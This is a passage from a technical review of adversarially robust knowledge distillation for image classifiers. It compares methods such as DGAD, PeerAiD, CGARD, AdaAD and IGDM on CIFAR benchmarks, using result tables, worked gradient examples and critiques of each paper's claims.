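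Maroto and colleagues treat the teacher's mistakes as a kind of label noise. In their view, a robust teacher never properly learns some of the training images, and blending in the true label compensates for its poor answers on them. In a test on the aeroplanes and cars in CIFAR-10, blending raised the student's probability for the correct class on images of every difficulty, and most on the hardest, which fits this explanation.

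One of their experiments isolates the effect of the correction. The teacher and student were both WideResNet-28 networks, trained with weight averaging and extra images from a generative model. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy in percent.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 58.18 | 29.58 |
| Student, teacher's answers only (β = 1) | 60.55 | 30.58 |
| Student, blended target (β = 0.8) | 61.23 | 30.67 |

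On CIFAR-10, imitation without any correction accounts for 2.37 of the 3.05 points the student gains over its teacher, and blending adds the other 0.68. On CIFAR-100, blending adds only 0.09 points under AutoAttack and lowers accuracy under PGD-20 by 0.24 points. The table gives no spread over repeated runs, but in other CIFAR-10 experiments with ResNet-18 and PGD-trained teachers, the standard deviation over four runs was between 0.13 and 0.17 points, so the 0.09-point difference on CIFAR-100 is too small to count as a gain.

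The ResNet-18 results do not isolate the effect of the correction. On CIFAR-100, the student reached 24.61%, far above the 19.67% of an adversarially trained network, but Maroto and colleagues had tuned both β and when they stopped training the teacher.

Blending matters much more with a teacher that has no adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, raising that teacher's share from 0.5 to 0.6 cut the ResNet-18 student's AutoAttack accuracy from 44.63% to 39.80%. The threshold above may explain this, because an ordinary network can put almost all its probability on a wrong class, and a share much above one half then leaves that class with the highest probability in the blended label. A robust teacher usually gives its wrong answers less probability, and Maroto and colleagues found that students of robust teachers did best with a high β. Later researchers also reported that mixing in true labels can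 destabilise the student.

### Swapping the wrong class with the right one

*Dynamic Guidance Adversarial Distillation with Enhanced Teacher Knowledge* (Park and Min, 2024) introduces DGAD, a method that corrects only the teacher's wrong answers. DGAD first checks the teacher's answer on each clean image in the batch. If the answer is wrong, the student trains only on the clean image. If it is right, the student trains only on the attacked image. Park and Min call this step misclassification-aware partitioning.

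Next comes the correction, error-corrective label swapping. Wherever the teacher's top class is wrong, the method exchanges the probability of that class with the probability of the correct one. With T̂ for the teacher's probabilities after any swap, the loss is

DGAD: KL(S(x), T̂(x)) on images the teacher misclassifies + KL(S(x̃), T̂(x̃)) on the others + c · ‖S(x) − S(x̃)‖₂ on all images

The last term penalises any difference between the student's answers on the clean and attacked images. For a ResNet-18 student, c is 5. The inner search comes from AdaAD, a 2023 method that looks for the point where teacher and student disagree most. AdaAD is also the baseline for the ablation.

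For the attacked cat, the correct class trails the top class by 0.3, so the method swaps their probabilities, changing (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The table compares the possible targets when the student gives (0.4, 0.5, 0.1). A negative gradient means training raises the logit.

| Target on the attacked cat | Cat, dog, ship | Gradient on the student's logits |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's answer | 0.30, 0.60, 0.10 | +0.10, −0.10, 0 |
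| Blend, β = 0.8 | 0.44, 0.48, 0.08 | −0.04, +0.02, +0.02 |
| Blend, β = 0.5 | 0.65, 0.30, 0.05 | −0.25, +0.20, +0.05 |
| Swap | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | −0.20, +0.20, 0 |

Park and Min prefer swapping to blending because a swap needs no β and corrects a mistake of any size. But a swap can change the teacher's ranking of the other classes. Suppose the teacher gives an image of a cat probabilities of 0.1 for cat, 0.6 for dog and 0.3 for ship. Swapping the cat and dog values trains the student to rate ship (0.3) above dog (0.1), although the teacher rated dog twice as likely as ship. Blending keeps dog above ship.

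Park and Min argue that the teacher's errors pass to the student, and that attacking an image the teacher already misclassifies makes its guidance worse. Their ablation tests the partition and the swap separately, using a WideResNet-34-10 teacher and a ResNet-18 student on CIFAR-10.

| Added to AdaAD | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.75 | 50.06 |
| Swap on adversarial inputs | 87.27 | 50.13 |
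| Partition | 86.92 | 50.82 |
| Partition, swap on adversarial inputs | 87.28 | 50.80 |
| Partition, swap on clean inputs | 87.81 | 50.26 |
| Partition, both swaps | 87.53 | 50.33 |
| Partition, consistency penalty | 87.19 | 50.52 |
| Partition, both swaps, consistency penalty | 87.58 | 50.63 |

Correcting the teacher's answers hardly affects robustness here. It adds 0.07 points of AutoAttack accuracy on its own and 0.11 when the partition and the penalty are already in place, but lowers accuracy by up to 0.56 points in the other three comparisons. It raises clean accuracy in every comparison, by 0.36 to 0.89 points. Park and Min's AutoAttack figures do not support their conclusion that correcting clean-image mistakes substantially improves robustness.

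The partition alone has the highest AutoAttack accuracy in the table. It keeps the teacher's predictions on attacked versions of misclassified images out of the loss, so its gain is consistent with the view that the teacher's wrong answers hurt the student. But those images are mostly hard ones, and the student might benefit just as much from a rule that stopped attacking hard images chosen by some other criterion. The ablation doesn't test such a rule.

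Park and Min also tried two alternatives to the swap. Blending gave 50.64% under AutoAttack, almost the same as the swap's 50.63%. Label smoothing, which ignores the teacher and spreads a fixed share of probability over all the classes, gave 49.86%. Smoothing had the highest PGD accuracy of the three, at 56.09% against 55.29% for the swap, so choosing by PGD alone would have meant choosing the method that was least robust under AutoAttack.

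The complete DGAD method beats AdaAD in all four teacher–student pairs on CIFAR-10, by 0.53 to 3.44 points under AutoAttack. The lead is largest with a MobileNetV2 student and a WideResNet-34-20 teacher. The advantage is less consistent on harder datasets. On CIFAR-100, DGAD leads by 0.65 points with MobileNetV2 but trails RSLAD by 0.11 with ResNet-18. On Tiny-ImageNet it scores 17.18%, below both ARD (17.23%) and AdaAD (17.41%), although Park and Min write that it outperforms every other method there.

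### Training a peer on the student's attacks

In PeerAiD, Jung and colleagues replace the pretrained teacher with a peer network, which starts from random weights and trains alongside the student on adversarial inputs crafted against the student. They expect the peer to classify these inputs more accurately than a fixed teacher, which never trained on them.

At each step, the inner search attacks only the student and looks for the x̃ that maximises KL(S(x̃), P(x)), where P stands for the peer's probabilities. Both networks then update on that input:

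Peer: γ₁ · CE(P(x̃), y) + γ₂ · t² · KL(Pᵗ(x̃), Sᵗ(x̃))

Student: λ₁ · CE(S(x̃), y) + λ₂ · t² · KL(Sᵗ(x̃), Pᵗ(x̃)) + λ₃ · t² · KL(Sᵗ(x̃), Sᵗ(x))

The peer learns mainly from the correct label and also from the student, with γ₂ setting the student's influence. The last term in the student's loss is the TRADES penalty.

The peer becomes far better than a pretrained teacher at classifying the student's adversarial inputs. Jung and colleagues compared three ResNet-18 networks as possible guides on CIFAR-100.

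| Guide | Clean images | PGD-20 inputs made against itself | Student-crafted inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer | 75.63 | 0.00 | 69.19 |
| Pretrained robust teacher | 57.30 | 24.15 | 39.46 |
| Pretrained ordinary teacher | 75.48 | 0.00 | 43.05 |

The peer answers 69.19% of the student-crafted inputs correctly, 29.73 points more than the robust teacher. Each guide's inputs were crafted against its own student, so the three rows use different test sets. This probably doesn't favour the peer, because its student was the most robust of the three, and Zhu and colleagues found that attacks on a more robust student are harder for the teacher.

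The peer is a specialist with no resistance to attacks on itself. Because it doesn't have to defend against them, it can keep the clean accuracy of an ordinary network. Even without adversarial training, the ordinary teacher also does better than the robust one on student-crafted inputs, so part of the robust teacher's problem is its low accuracy on clean images.

Whether better answers produce a better student is a separate question. Using the same loss, Jung and colleagues trained a student with a peer and another with a pretrained robust teacher, which reached 29.69% and 24.48% accuracy under PGD-20, respectively. But this loss seems to suit a fixed teacher badly. In the same paper, RSLAD and IAD, which both use fixed teachers, reach 30.78% and 30.28%, more than PeerAiD itself. The comparison therefore shows that a peer helps under PeerAiD's own loss, but not that correct answers help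 in general.

It is also unclear how the CIFAR students use those answers. The appendix of *PeerAiD* (2024) sets λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 0 on CIFAR, so the student does not imitate the peer, which is used only in the inner search. The commands in the public code reverse these values, which would make the student imitate the peer and ignore the hard label. The two weights are also reversed for Tiny-ImageNet, so either the paper or the code has probably swapped their names. Jung and colleagues describe a distillation term in the student's loss and vary its temperature on CIFAR-100, which favours the version in the code.

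PeerAiD's accuracy under AutoAttack is 0.73 to 1.66 points higher than the best earlier method's in all six combinations of dataset and network. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it reaches 52.57%, against 51.03% for RSLAD. However, Jung and colleagues averaged the student's weights over the later part of training for PeerAiD and AKD² but not for RSLAD, so the PeerAiD and RSLAD scores are not directly comparable. On Tiny-ImageNet, weight averaging raises PeerAiD's accuracy from 20.00% to 21.67%. Without it, PeerAiD is level with AKD² (20.01%) and slightly ahead of IAD (19.62%), both of which use averaging.

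On CIFAR-100, a larger peer didn't help. A ResNet-18 student reached 26.99% with a WideResNet-34-10 peer and 27.33% with a ResNet-18 peer. PeerAiD needs no pretraining, which saves time only if a robust teacher isn't already available. With WideResNet-34-10 on the same dataset, PeerAiD took 30.5 hours on one graphics card, while IAD took 32.2 hours including the teacher's training and 20.5 hours without it.

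Training both networks at once can give the student a target that keeps changing. *CARD* (2026) waits until the student has finished a first round of distillation before repairing the teacher. It then freezes the student, refines the teacher with the student's feedback, and uses the improved teacher to strengthen the student further.

### Finding an input that the teacher classifies well

A teacher that fails at x̃, the adversarial input crafted against the student, may still do well elsewhere in the box around the image. CGARD, introduced in *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), keeps the teacher fixed and searches for such a point, a "collaborative" input x⁺, at the same time as it searches for x̃.

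max over x̃ and x⁺ in the box of D(S(x̃), T(x⁺)), subject to CE(T(x⁺), y) ≤ CE(T(x), y)

D is the average of the KL divergences in both directions. Both inputs start at the clean image plus a little noise. Ten rounds of PGD with the usual step size then move both inputs to increase D. If the teacher's cross-entropy after a round is higher at x⁺ than at the clean image, x⁺ is reset to the clean image before the next round.

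The constraint means that the teacher gives the correct class at least as much probability at x⁺ as on the clean image. This guarantees a correct answer at x⁺ only when the correct class has more than half the probability on the clean image. For example, suppose the teacher gives a clean cat image probabilities of 0.40 for "cat", 0.35 for "dog" and 0.25 for a third class. Probabilities of 0.41, 0.50 and 0.09 at x⁺ would satisfy the constraint, but the teacher's top answer would be "dog".

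The student then learns from the teacher's answers at both points:

CGARD: 0.3 · KL(S(x̃), T(x⁺)) + 0.7 · KL(S(x̃), T(x̃))

This works like label mixing, with the teacher's favourable answer in place of the hard label. Suppose the teacher gives (0.8, 0.15, 0.05) at x⁺ for the attacked cat and (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) at x̃. The combined target is (0.45, 0.465, 0.085). "Dog" still has a slightly higher target than "cat", but the target for "cat" is now above the student's 0.40, so the update raises the cat logit.

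Li and colleagues argue that earlier methods leave good answers unused, not that wrong answers do particular damage. They support this with a bound on the teacher's stability. Let m be the gap between the teacher's logit for the correct class and its highest logit for any other. A low cross-entropy (CE) forces m to be large, since m ≥ −log(e^CE − 1). If a perturbation of size d can change each logit by at most L · d, then any perturbation that changes the teacher's prediction must have size at least m/(2L). Raising the correct class's probability from 0.7 to 0.8 therefore raises the guaranteed minimum size from 0.85/(2L) to 1.39/(2L). The bound is positive only when the correct class has more than half the probability. It applies only to the teacher, and the derivation does not connect the teacher's stability at x⁺ with the student's robustness.

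Li and colleagues reran all the baselines, using a robust WideResNet-34-10 as the fixed teacher for methods that need one. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy.

| Student and dataset | Best baseline | CGARD | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 52.02 (AdaAD) | 52.46 | 0.44 |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | 50.28 (RSLAD) | 50.86 | 0.58 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 28.00 (RSLAD) | 28.49 | 0.49 |
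| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-100 | 26.94 (RSLAD) | 27.66 | 0.72 |

The gains are consistent but small, and the tables don't show how much results vary across repeated runs. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy is 1.32 points below that baseline's with ResNet-18 and 0.92 below with MobileNetV2. PeerAiD does worse in these reruns than in its own paper. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it scores 50.25%, 1.24 points below RSLAD.

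An ablation on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 tests the correction almost directly, because it keeps the joint search and changes only the target. Training on T(x̃) alone, which contains the teacher's errors, gave 51.83% accuracy under AutoAttack, and training on the more favourable T(x⁺) alone gave 51.84%. If the errors in T(x̃) were a serious handicap, switching targets should have helped, but it made no measurable difference. Combining the two targets gave 52.46%.

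The search method had a larger effect. Li and colleagues also tried a sequential version that first finds the favourable input, fixes the teacher's answer there, and then attacks the student. It scored 51.01%, 1.45 points below the joint search and about a point below their AdaAD baseline, even though it also used a favourable input for the teacher.

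## Training on the inputs where teacher and student disagree most

CGARD's ablation suggests that how a method picks its training inputs can matter more than correcting the teacher's answers on them. Huang, Chen and colleagues focused on picking inputs in *Boosting Accuracy and Robustness of Student Models via Adaptive Adversarial Distillation*, presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2023. Their method, adaptive adversarial distillation (AdaAD), is the source of DGAD's search. It finds the point in the box around an image where the teacher's and student's probabilities differ most, and trains the student to match the teacher there without correcting the teacher's answer.

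### From matching everywhere to matching at the worst point

Ideally, a student would give the same probabilities as its teacher at every point of the box around every image. As a loss, that is

average over images x, and over all x̃ in the box around x, of KL(S(x̃), T(x̃))

Nobody can compute this average. A CIFAR image has 3,072 colour values, and at a search radius of 8/255 each can take up to 17 levels, so the box holds up to 17 to the power of 3,072 images. Huang and colleagues replace the average over the box with the largest value in it, which the average cannot exceed:

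AdaAD: min over the student's weights of the average over x of [ max over x̃ in the box of KL(S(x̃), T(x̃)) ]

If the maximum disagreement falls to zero, the networks agree everywhere in the box. Otherwise, the maximum is only an upper bound on the average disagreement, so training could lower the maximum without lowering the average.

A student that matches its teacher closely enough also inherits its robustness. If the KL divergence between the teacher's and student's predictions on an input is at most K, Pinsker's inequality implies that no class's probability differs between them by more than √(K/2). The student therefore classifies the input correctly if the teacher's probability for the correct class exceeds that of every other class by more than √(2K). If K is 0.02, a lead of more than 0.2 is enough.

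RSLAD's objective gives a similar guarantee under a weaker condition. Its target is T(x), so the student is right across the whole box if the teacher's lead on the clean image exceeds √(2K), even if the teacher fails elsewhere in the box. AdaAD's guarantee covers only the points where the teacher is right. The case for AdaAD therefore depends on whether it can reach a smaller K than RSLAD. It may do so when the student is small, because such a student may be able to follow the teacher's changing answers closely but lack the capacity to give the same answer across the box.

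### A search through both networks

AdaAD uses the usual ten rounds of PGD with a step of 2/255, but the quantity it increases depends on the image through the teacher as well as the student. Let sₖ and tₖ be the student's and the teacher's logits for class k, and let ∇ be the gradient with respect to the pixels. Then

∇KL(S(x̃), T(x̃)) = Σ (Sₖ − Tₖ) · ∇sₖ + Σ Tₖ · (log(Tₖ/Sₖ) − KL) · ∇tₖ

where all the probabilities are those at x̃. The student's part, on the left, changes the image so that the student's answer moves away from the teacher's. The teacher's part does the reverse and moves the teacher's answer away from the student's. RSLAD's search has only the student's part, with T(x) in place of T(x̃).

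This makes AdaAD expensive, because it runs the teacher, usually by far the larger network, forwards and backwards in each of the ten rounds.

The outer step then trains the student on the point that the search returns:

AdaAD: (1 − α) · KL(S(x), T(x)) + α · KL(S(x̃), T(x̃))

Here α is a fixed balance, as in RSLAD. Huang and colleagues set it to 1, which removes the clean term.

### Why a fixed target may make the student too smooth

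ARD and RSLAD train the student on attacked images using the teacher's output on the clean image as the target, while adversarial training uses the hard label. With either target, the loss on attacked images reaches its minimum only if the student's output is constant across the perturbation box. Huang and colleagues argue that this pressure towards a constant output overcorrects the network and causes much of the clean accuracy loss usually seen in robust training. Even a robust teacher's probabilities vary within the box, so a fixed target requires the small network to be flatter than the large one.

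The dataset gives a label for x but no probabilities for the altered copies, and Huang and colleagues treat T(x̃) as a good estimate of those probabilities. This is questionable because the correct class is the same throughout the box, so a teacher that changes its class there is wrong. But robustness only requires the student's top class to stay the same, and a fixed target also penalises the student for becoming less confident towards the edge of the box.

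A two-class example shows how the choice of search changes what the student learns. The first class is correct, and the teacher gives (0.8, 0.2) on the clean image. The table lists three points in the box and the value each search assigns to them.

| Point | Student | Teacher | RSLAD: KL(S(x̃), T(x)) | AdaAD: KL(S(x̃), T(x̃)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30, 0.70 | 0.35, 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.006 |
| B | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.78, 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
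| C | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.20, 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.53 |

If the box held only A and B, RSLAD would train at A, where the student's answer is worst. The target there is (0.8, 0.2), so the gradient on the correct class's logit is 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5, which pushes the student strongly towards the right answer. But RSLAD would then be training the student to succeed on an input where the teacher, a much larger network, fails.

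AdaAD would ignore A, because the student already nearly matches the teacher there. It would train at B, where the teacher is still confident and the student's output is 0.5. The gradient there is 0.5 − 0.78 = −0.28, which is smaller but pushes the student towards an output that a network can learn, since the teacher learned it.

The drawback is that AdaAD leaves the student's mistake at A uncorrected. An attacker looks for the student's errors, whether or not the teacher shares them, and could therefore use A.

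### When the teacher is the one in error

At point C the student is right and the teacher is wrong. AdaAD gives C a value of 0.53, three times that of B, so the search picks C. The outer step then trains the student towards the teacher's output, (0.2, 0.8). The gradient on the correct class's logit is 0.7 − 0.2 = +0.5, so the update lowers that logit and makes a correct prediction worse. RSLAD gives C only 0.03 and would not pick it.

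This risk is greater for AdaAD than for AKD², which also trains the student to match T(x̃). AKD² attacks only the student, so the teacher's errors on the resulting inputs are a side effect. AdaAD's search also follows the teacher's gradient, and a point where only the teacher fails satisfies its objective as well as one where only the student fails.

Huang and colleagues accept that training on points the teacher misclassifies is undesirable, and they combine AdaAD with IAD to form AdaIAD. AdaIAD keeps AdaAD's search and adds IAD's partial trust, which reduces the teacher's weight as its probability for the correct class falls. They describe the combination in words but do not give a formula for its loss.

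If AdaIAD uses IAD's exponent of 0.1, the teacher keeps 85% of its weight at C, and the combination hardly helps there. Suppose the student gives (0.8, 0.2) on the clean image. Giving this soft label the other 15% of the weight reduces the gradient on the correct logit from +0.50 to +0.41, so training still lowers that logit. Even with an exponent of 1, the gradient would still be positive, at +0.02.

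### Results with the usual search radius

Huang and colleagues trained every distillation method for 200 epochs and evaluated the checkpoint that was most accurate under a ten-step PGD attack. On CIFAR-10 they used two pretrained teachers, a WideResNet-34-20 with 57.71% accuracy under AutoAttack and a WideResNet-34-10 with 51.79%. On CIFAR-100 the teacher was a WideResNet-34-10 with 30.57% accuracy under the same attack. The table gives the students' AutoAttack accuracy in percent.

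| Student and dataset | Teacher | Best earlier method | AdaAD | AdaIAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-34-20 | 49.85 (IAD) | 51.37 | 52.96 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-34-10 | 49.21 (TRADES) | 50.06 | 50.74 |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-34-20 | 47.11 (IAD) | 47.66 | 49.29 |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-34-10 | 47.18 (RSLAD) | 47.97 | 46.03 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-34-10 | 27.77 (RSLAD) | 26.74 | 27.98 |
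| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-34-10 | 24.65 (AKD) | 25.91 | 26.43 |

With a ResNet-18 student and the stronger CIFAR-10 teacher, AdaAD leads the best earlier method by 1.52 points and AdaIAD by 3.11. AdaAD also has higher clean accuracy than every earlier method in all six settings, by 0.38 to 4.26 points. Most methods described so far lost clean accuracy as they gained robustness, so this result is good evidence for the argument about smoothness.

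But neither method is best in every setting. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, AdaAD trails RSLAD by 1.03 points. On CIFAR-10 with a MobileNetV2 student and the WideResNet-34-10 teacher, AdaIAD trails AdaAD by 1.94 points and also trails RSLAD and ARD.

Huang and colleagues also report that, unlike ARD and RSLAD, their methods gain more from a stronger teacher. This holds for AdaIAD with both students. When the stronger CIFAR-10 teacher replaces the weaker one, AdaAD gains 1.31 points with ResNet-18 but loses 0.31 with MobileNetV2.

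The baselines may be weaker than they need to be. RSLAD was trained for 200 epochs in these experiments, compared with 300 in its own paper. With the WideResNet-34-10 teacher and a ResNet-18 student, all four earlier distillation methods scored below TRADES, which uses no teacher.

AdaAD's advantage does not depend on a large teacher. When an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with 47.69% accuracy taught another ResNet-18, the student reached 49.61% with AdaAD and 50.19% with AdaIAD, against 49.06% with RSLAD.

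In *Indirect Gradient Matching for Adversarial Robust Distillation*, Lee, Cho and Kim (2023) reran both methods with the same teachers and a ResNet-18 student, and did not reproduce the gain from adding partial trust.

| Source of the result | CIFAR-10, AdaAD | CIFAR-10, AdaIAD | CIFAR-100, AdaAD | CIFAR-100, AdaIAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 51.37 | 52.96 | 26.74 | 27.98 |
| Lee and colleagues | 52.47 | 52.30 | 27.81 | 27.83 |

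AdaIAD's lead of 1.59 points on CIFAR-10 became a deficit of 0.17, and its lead on CIFAR-100 shrank from 1.24 to 0.02. AdaAD scored more than a point higher than in the original paper on both datasets. That difference between two runs of the same method is as large as many of the gains that papers in this field report.

### Searching a larger box

AdaAD searches for inputs where teacher and student disagree, and the student does not necessarily fail badly on them. Huang and colleagues reasoned that they could therefore enlarge the search radius. With a fixed target, a larger radius yields harder inputs that must still receive the original answer, and a small network soon cannot fit them. AdaAD's target changes with the input. At a radius of 32/255, each colour value can move by about an eighth of its full range, and if the image begins to resemble another class, the teacher's probabilities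 can change accordingly.

They trained ResNet-18 students on CIFAR-10 with perturbation radii of 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255, and tested them all against AutoAttack at 8/255. As the training radius grew, AdaAD's AutoAttack accuracy rose from 51.37% to 54.23% with the WideResNet-34-20 teacher and from 50.06% to 52.86% with the WideResNet-34-10, while its clean accuracy hardly changed. At the largest radius, every other method fell below 60% clean accuracy and 40% AutoAttack accuracy. AdaAD's 54.23% was 1.75 points higher than the accuracy of the best ResNet-18 trained without additional data augmentation on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust networks, at the time.

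The paper's default search takes ten steps of 2/255, and the paper gives no other setting for the larger boxes. If the default applied there too, a search starting close to the clean image could move each colour value by at most about 20/255, so it would never reach the edge of the 32/255 box. The gain would then come from removing the old boundary at 8/255, and the effective radius would be closer to 20/255.

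The result with the weaker teacher also shows that matching the teacher more closely is not the whole reason AdaAD's wider search helps. The student's robustness is 52.86%, higher than the teacher's 51.79%. A student that matched its teacher at every point would have exactly the teacher's robustness, so the excess must come from places where the two differ. Either the student makes errors in different places, or its training smooths it in a way that the teacher's training did not.

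### Does the teacher have to take part in the search?

Lee and colleagues tested this by keeping AdaAD's outer step, with T(x̃) as the target, and replacing its search with a PGD attack on the student alone. The students were ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-100. The three teachers, named after their training recipes, have AutoAttack accuracies of 38.83% (BDM-AT), 30.57% (LTD) and 39.18% (IKL-AT). The table also includes Lee and colleagues' proposed method, the indirect gradient distillation module (IGDM), with and without the teacher in the search.

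| Method | BDM-AT teacher | LTD teacher | IKL-AT teacher | Minutes per pass | Memory (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaAD | 28.06 | 27.81 | 26.89 | 10.6–12.1 | 4,711–4,900 |
| AdaAD, attack on the student alone | 25.62 | 26.57 | 23.37 | 2.3–2.4 | 2,063–2,634 |
| AdaAD with IGDM | 30.32 | 28.87 | 29.22 | 11.2–13.3 | 4,711–4,900 |
| AdaAD with IGDM, attack on the student alone | 29.34 | 28.12 | 28.94 | 3.4–3.6 | 2,611–3,187 |

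AdaAD loses between 1.24 and 3.52 points when the teacher is left out of the search. The two-class example suggests why. An attack on the student alone would pick A, where the student's answer is worst, but the target at A is the teacher's wrong answer of (0.35, 0.65). The gradient there is only −0.05, so the student learns almost nothing. When the target is the teacher's output on the adversarial input, the search therefore needs to look for inputs where teacher and student disagree.

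With the BDM-AT teacher, using the simpler attack would cut the time AdaAD takes for 200 passes from about 35 hours to about 7.5 hours.

#### Matching the slope instead of searching for the worst point

IGDM recovers the lost robustness by adding a term to the outer step. It relies on the fact that adversarially trained networks are nearly linear over small distances. For a network with logits f and a perturbation δ,

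f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + J · δ

where the matrix J holds the slope of each logit with respect to each pixel. Lee and colleagues added random noise of up to 8/255 to images and measured how much of each teacher's output the linear formula missed. The error was 1.2% to 1.6%. In a network trained without attacks, the error grew throughout training.

Subtracting the output at x − δ from the output at x + δ cancels f(x) and leaves about 2J · δ, a measure of the slope in the direction of δ. IGDM trains the student to have the same difference as the teacher:

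IGDM: loss of the base method + α · KL( s(x + δ) − s(x − δ), t(x + δ) − t(x − δ) )

Here s and t are the two networks' logits, δ is the perturbation the search has already found, and α is a fixed weight. The extra term requires each network's output at x − δ, so a pass takes 3.4 minutes instead of 2.3.

If both networks are nearly linear across the box, the distance between their outputs at x + δ is at most the distance at x plus the difference due to their slopes. A student with the teacher's value and slope at the image therefore closely matches the teacher throughout the box, which is close to AdaAD's aim, and the search matters less. In the table, IGDM without the teacher in the search is 0.31 to 2.05 points more robust than the original AdaAD with each of the three teachers, and takes less than a third of the time. Putting the teacher back in the search adds another 0.28 to 0.98 points.

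Lee and colleagues tried computing the slopes and matching them directly as an addition to ARD, but this did not work with any of the thirteen weights they tested. The best AutoAttack accuracy was 25.33%, compared with 24.77% for ARD alone and 28.79% for ARD with IGDM. A weight large enough to bring the slopes together stopped the rest of the loss from converging.

They also measured how closely each student matched its teacher at random points in the box, which is the ideal objective behind AdaAD. The table gives the average distance between the two networks' outputs (lower is better).

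| Method | BDM-AT teacher | LTD teacher | IKL-AT teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSLAD | 0.190 | 0.169 | 0.223 |
| AdaAD | 0.179 | 0.135 | 0.250 |
| AdaAD with IGDM | 0.129 | 0.125 | 0.134 |

AdaAD matches the teacher better than RSLAD in two cases and worse in the third. Training at the point where teacher and student disagree most reduced their average disagreement less reliably than one would expect from the derivation. Matching the slope reduced it in all three cases.

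Comparing IGDM with the TRADES penalty also tests the argument about smoothness. A robust teacher's output changes little within the box, so IGDM might merely make the student flatter, as the TRADES penalty does. Lee and colleagues compared the two using ARD as the base method and BDM-AT as the teacher.

| Added to ARD | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61.51 | 24.77 |
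| TRADES penalty, weight 1 | 57.86 | 25.95 |
| TRADES penalty, weight 20 | 50.87 | 26.30 |
| IGDM | 61.62 | 28.79 |

Of the seven penalty weights tested, 20 gave the highest AutoAttack accuracy, but it lowered clean accuracy by more than ten points. Training the student to change as the teacher changes improved robustness far more, with no loss of clean accuracy. This result comes from one teacher on one dataset, but it is better evidence that too much constancy harms the student than AdaAD's comparisons, which change the search and the target together.

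When the loss includes IGDM, RSLAD's search can do as well as AdaAD's with less computation. On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18 student, RSLAD with IGDM trails AdaAD with IGDM by 0.12 to 0.54 points across all three teachers. With a MobileNetV2 student, it leads by 0.35 to 2.71 points across the same teachers. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, AdaAD with IGDM leads by 3.20 points. The two methods also use different targets, so the search may not be the only cause of these gaps.

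#### The same search under another name

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MMARD*, use the same search as AdaAD, maximising KL(S(x̃), T(x̃)), but justify it differently. They neither cite AdaAD nor compare with it. A robust teacher's prediction on a clean image lies far from its decision boundary, where its top class changes. They argue that a search based on that prediction misses inputs near the boundary, which are the most informative for the student.

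MMARD adds a term to the outer step that compares the teacher's answers on clean and attacked images. It treats T(x), T(x̃) and the hard label y as the corners of a triangle and trains the student to match the cosine of the angle at y. In the example of the attacked cat, the teacher gives (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) on the clean image and (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) on the attacked one, for a cosine of 0.980. The student gives (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), for a cosine of 0.996. For small differences the penalty is half the square of the difference, or about 0.0001 here, so the added term would have little influence on that image compared with the KL term, which is 0.023.

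MMARD's experiments use RSLAD's teacher and train a ResNet-18 student for 300 passes over CIFAR-10, so they compare AdaAD's search with RSLAD at RSLAD's full training length. Together, the experiments show how much each change contributes.

| Search | Outer step | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| RSLAD's | RSLAD's | 51.49 |
| Largest disagreement | RSLAD's | 51.71 |
| Largest disagreement | KL(S(x̃), T(x̃)) | 52.05 |
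| Largest disagreement | KL(S(x̃), T(x̃)) and the triangle term | 52.50 |

The row with 52.05% is effectively AdaAD, and it leads RSLAD by 0.56 points. Huang and colleagues reported leads of 1.61 and 2.71 points with the same type of student on the same dataset, but with other teachers and a shorter RSLAD run. The new search alone adds 0.22 points here. It adds 0.59 points in ARD and 0.36 in IAD, and it raises clean accuracy in all three methods by 1.00 to 2.21 points.

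These gains from the search are much smaller than the losses that Lee and colleagues saw when they removed the teacher. The choice of target and the change of dataset probably each explain part of the difference. ARD, IAD and RSLAD all use the clean-input target, which gives a useful gradient at points such as A, so they lose little robustness when the search ignores the teacher. AdaAD's target gives almost no useful gradient there. Wang and colleagues saw a clear drop in robustness when they combined RSLAD's search with MMARD's outer step, which fits this explanation.

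MMARD's advantage over RSLAD grew with larger teachers. In 50-epoch runs with four teachers, from a ResNet-18 to a WideResNet-70-16, the MMARD student's AutoAttack accuracy stayed between 47.02% and 47.76%. The RSLAD student's ranged from 40.14% to 46.45% and was lowest with the largest teacher. Such short runs can show which methods learn quickly from a large teacher, but not how the methods compare after full training.

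#### Estimating the teacher's response

Lee and Chung keep the teacher in the search but avoid most of its cost. In an appendix, they use the near-linearity that IGDM relies on to predict how the teacher's answer changes, so the search no longer has to run the teacher in every round. It works as follows:

1. Run the teacher once on the clean image and store its logits.
2. Run it backwards once to get the gradient of the correct class's logit with respect to the pixels.
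3. In each round of PGD, estimate that logit at x + δ by adding the product of the gradient and δ, multiplied by a fixed weight. Leave the other logits at their clean values.
4. Turn the logits into probabilities, compute their KL divergence from the student's probabilities at x + δ, and move δ to increase it.

The algorithm linearises the teacher, so only the student needs a new forward and backward pass in each round. The appendix's printed formula linearises the student instead. Lee and Chung report that the search runs nearly four times as fast as AdaAD's, with comparable robustness. The outer step takes as long as before, so the speedup over a whole training run is somewhat smaller.

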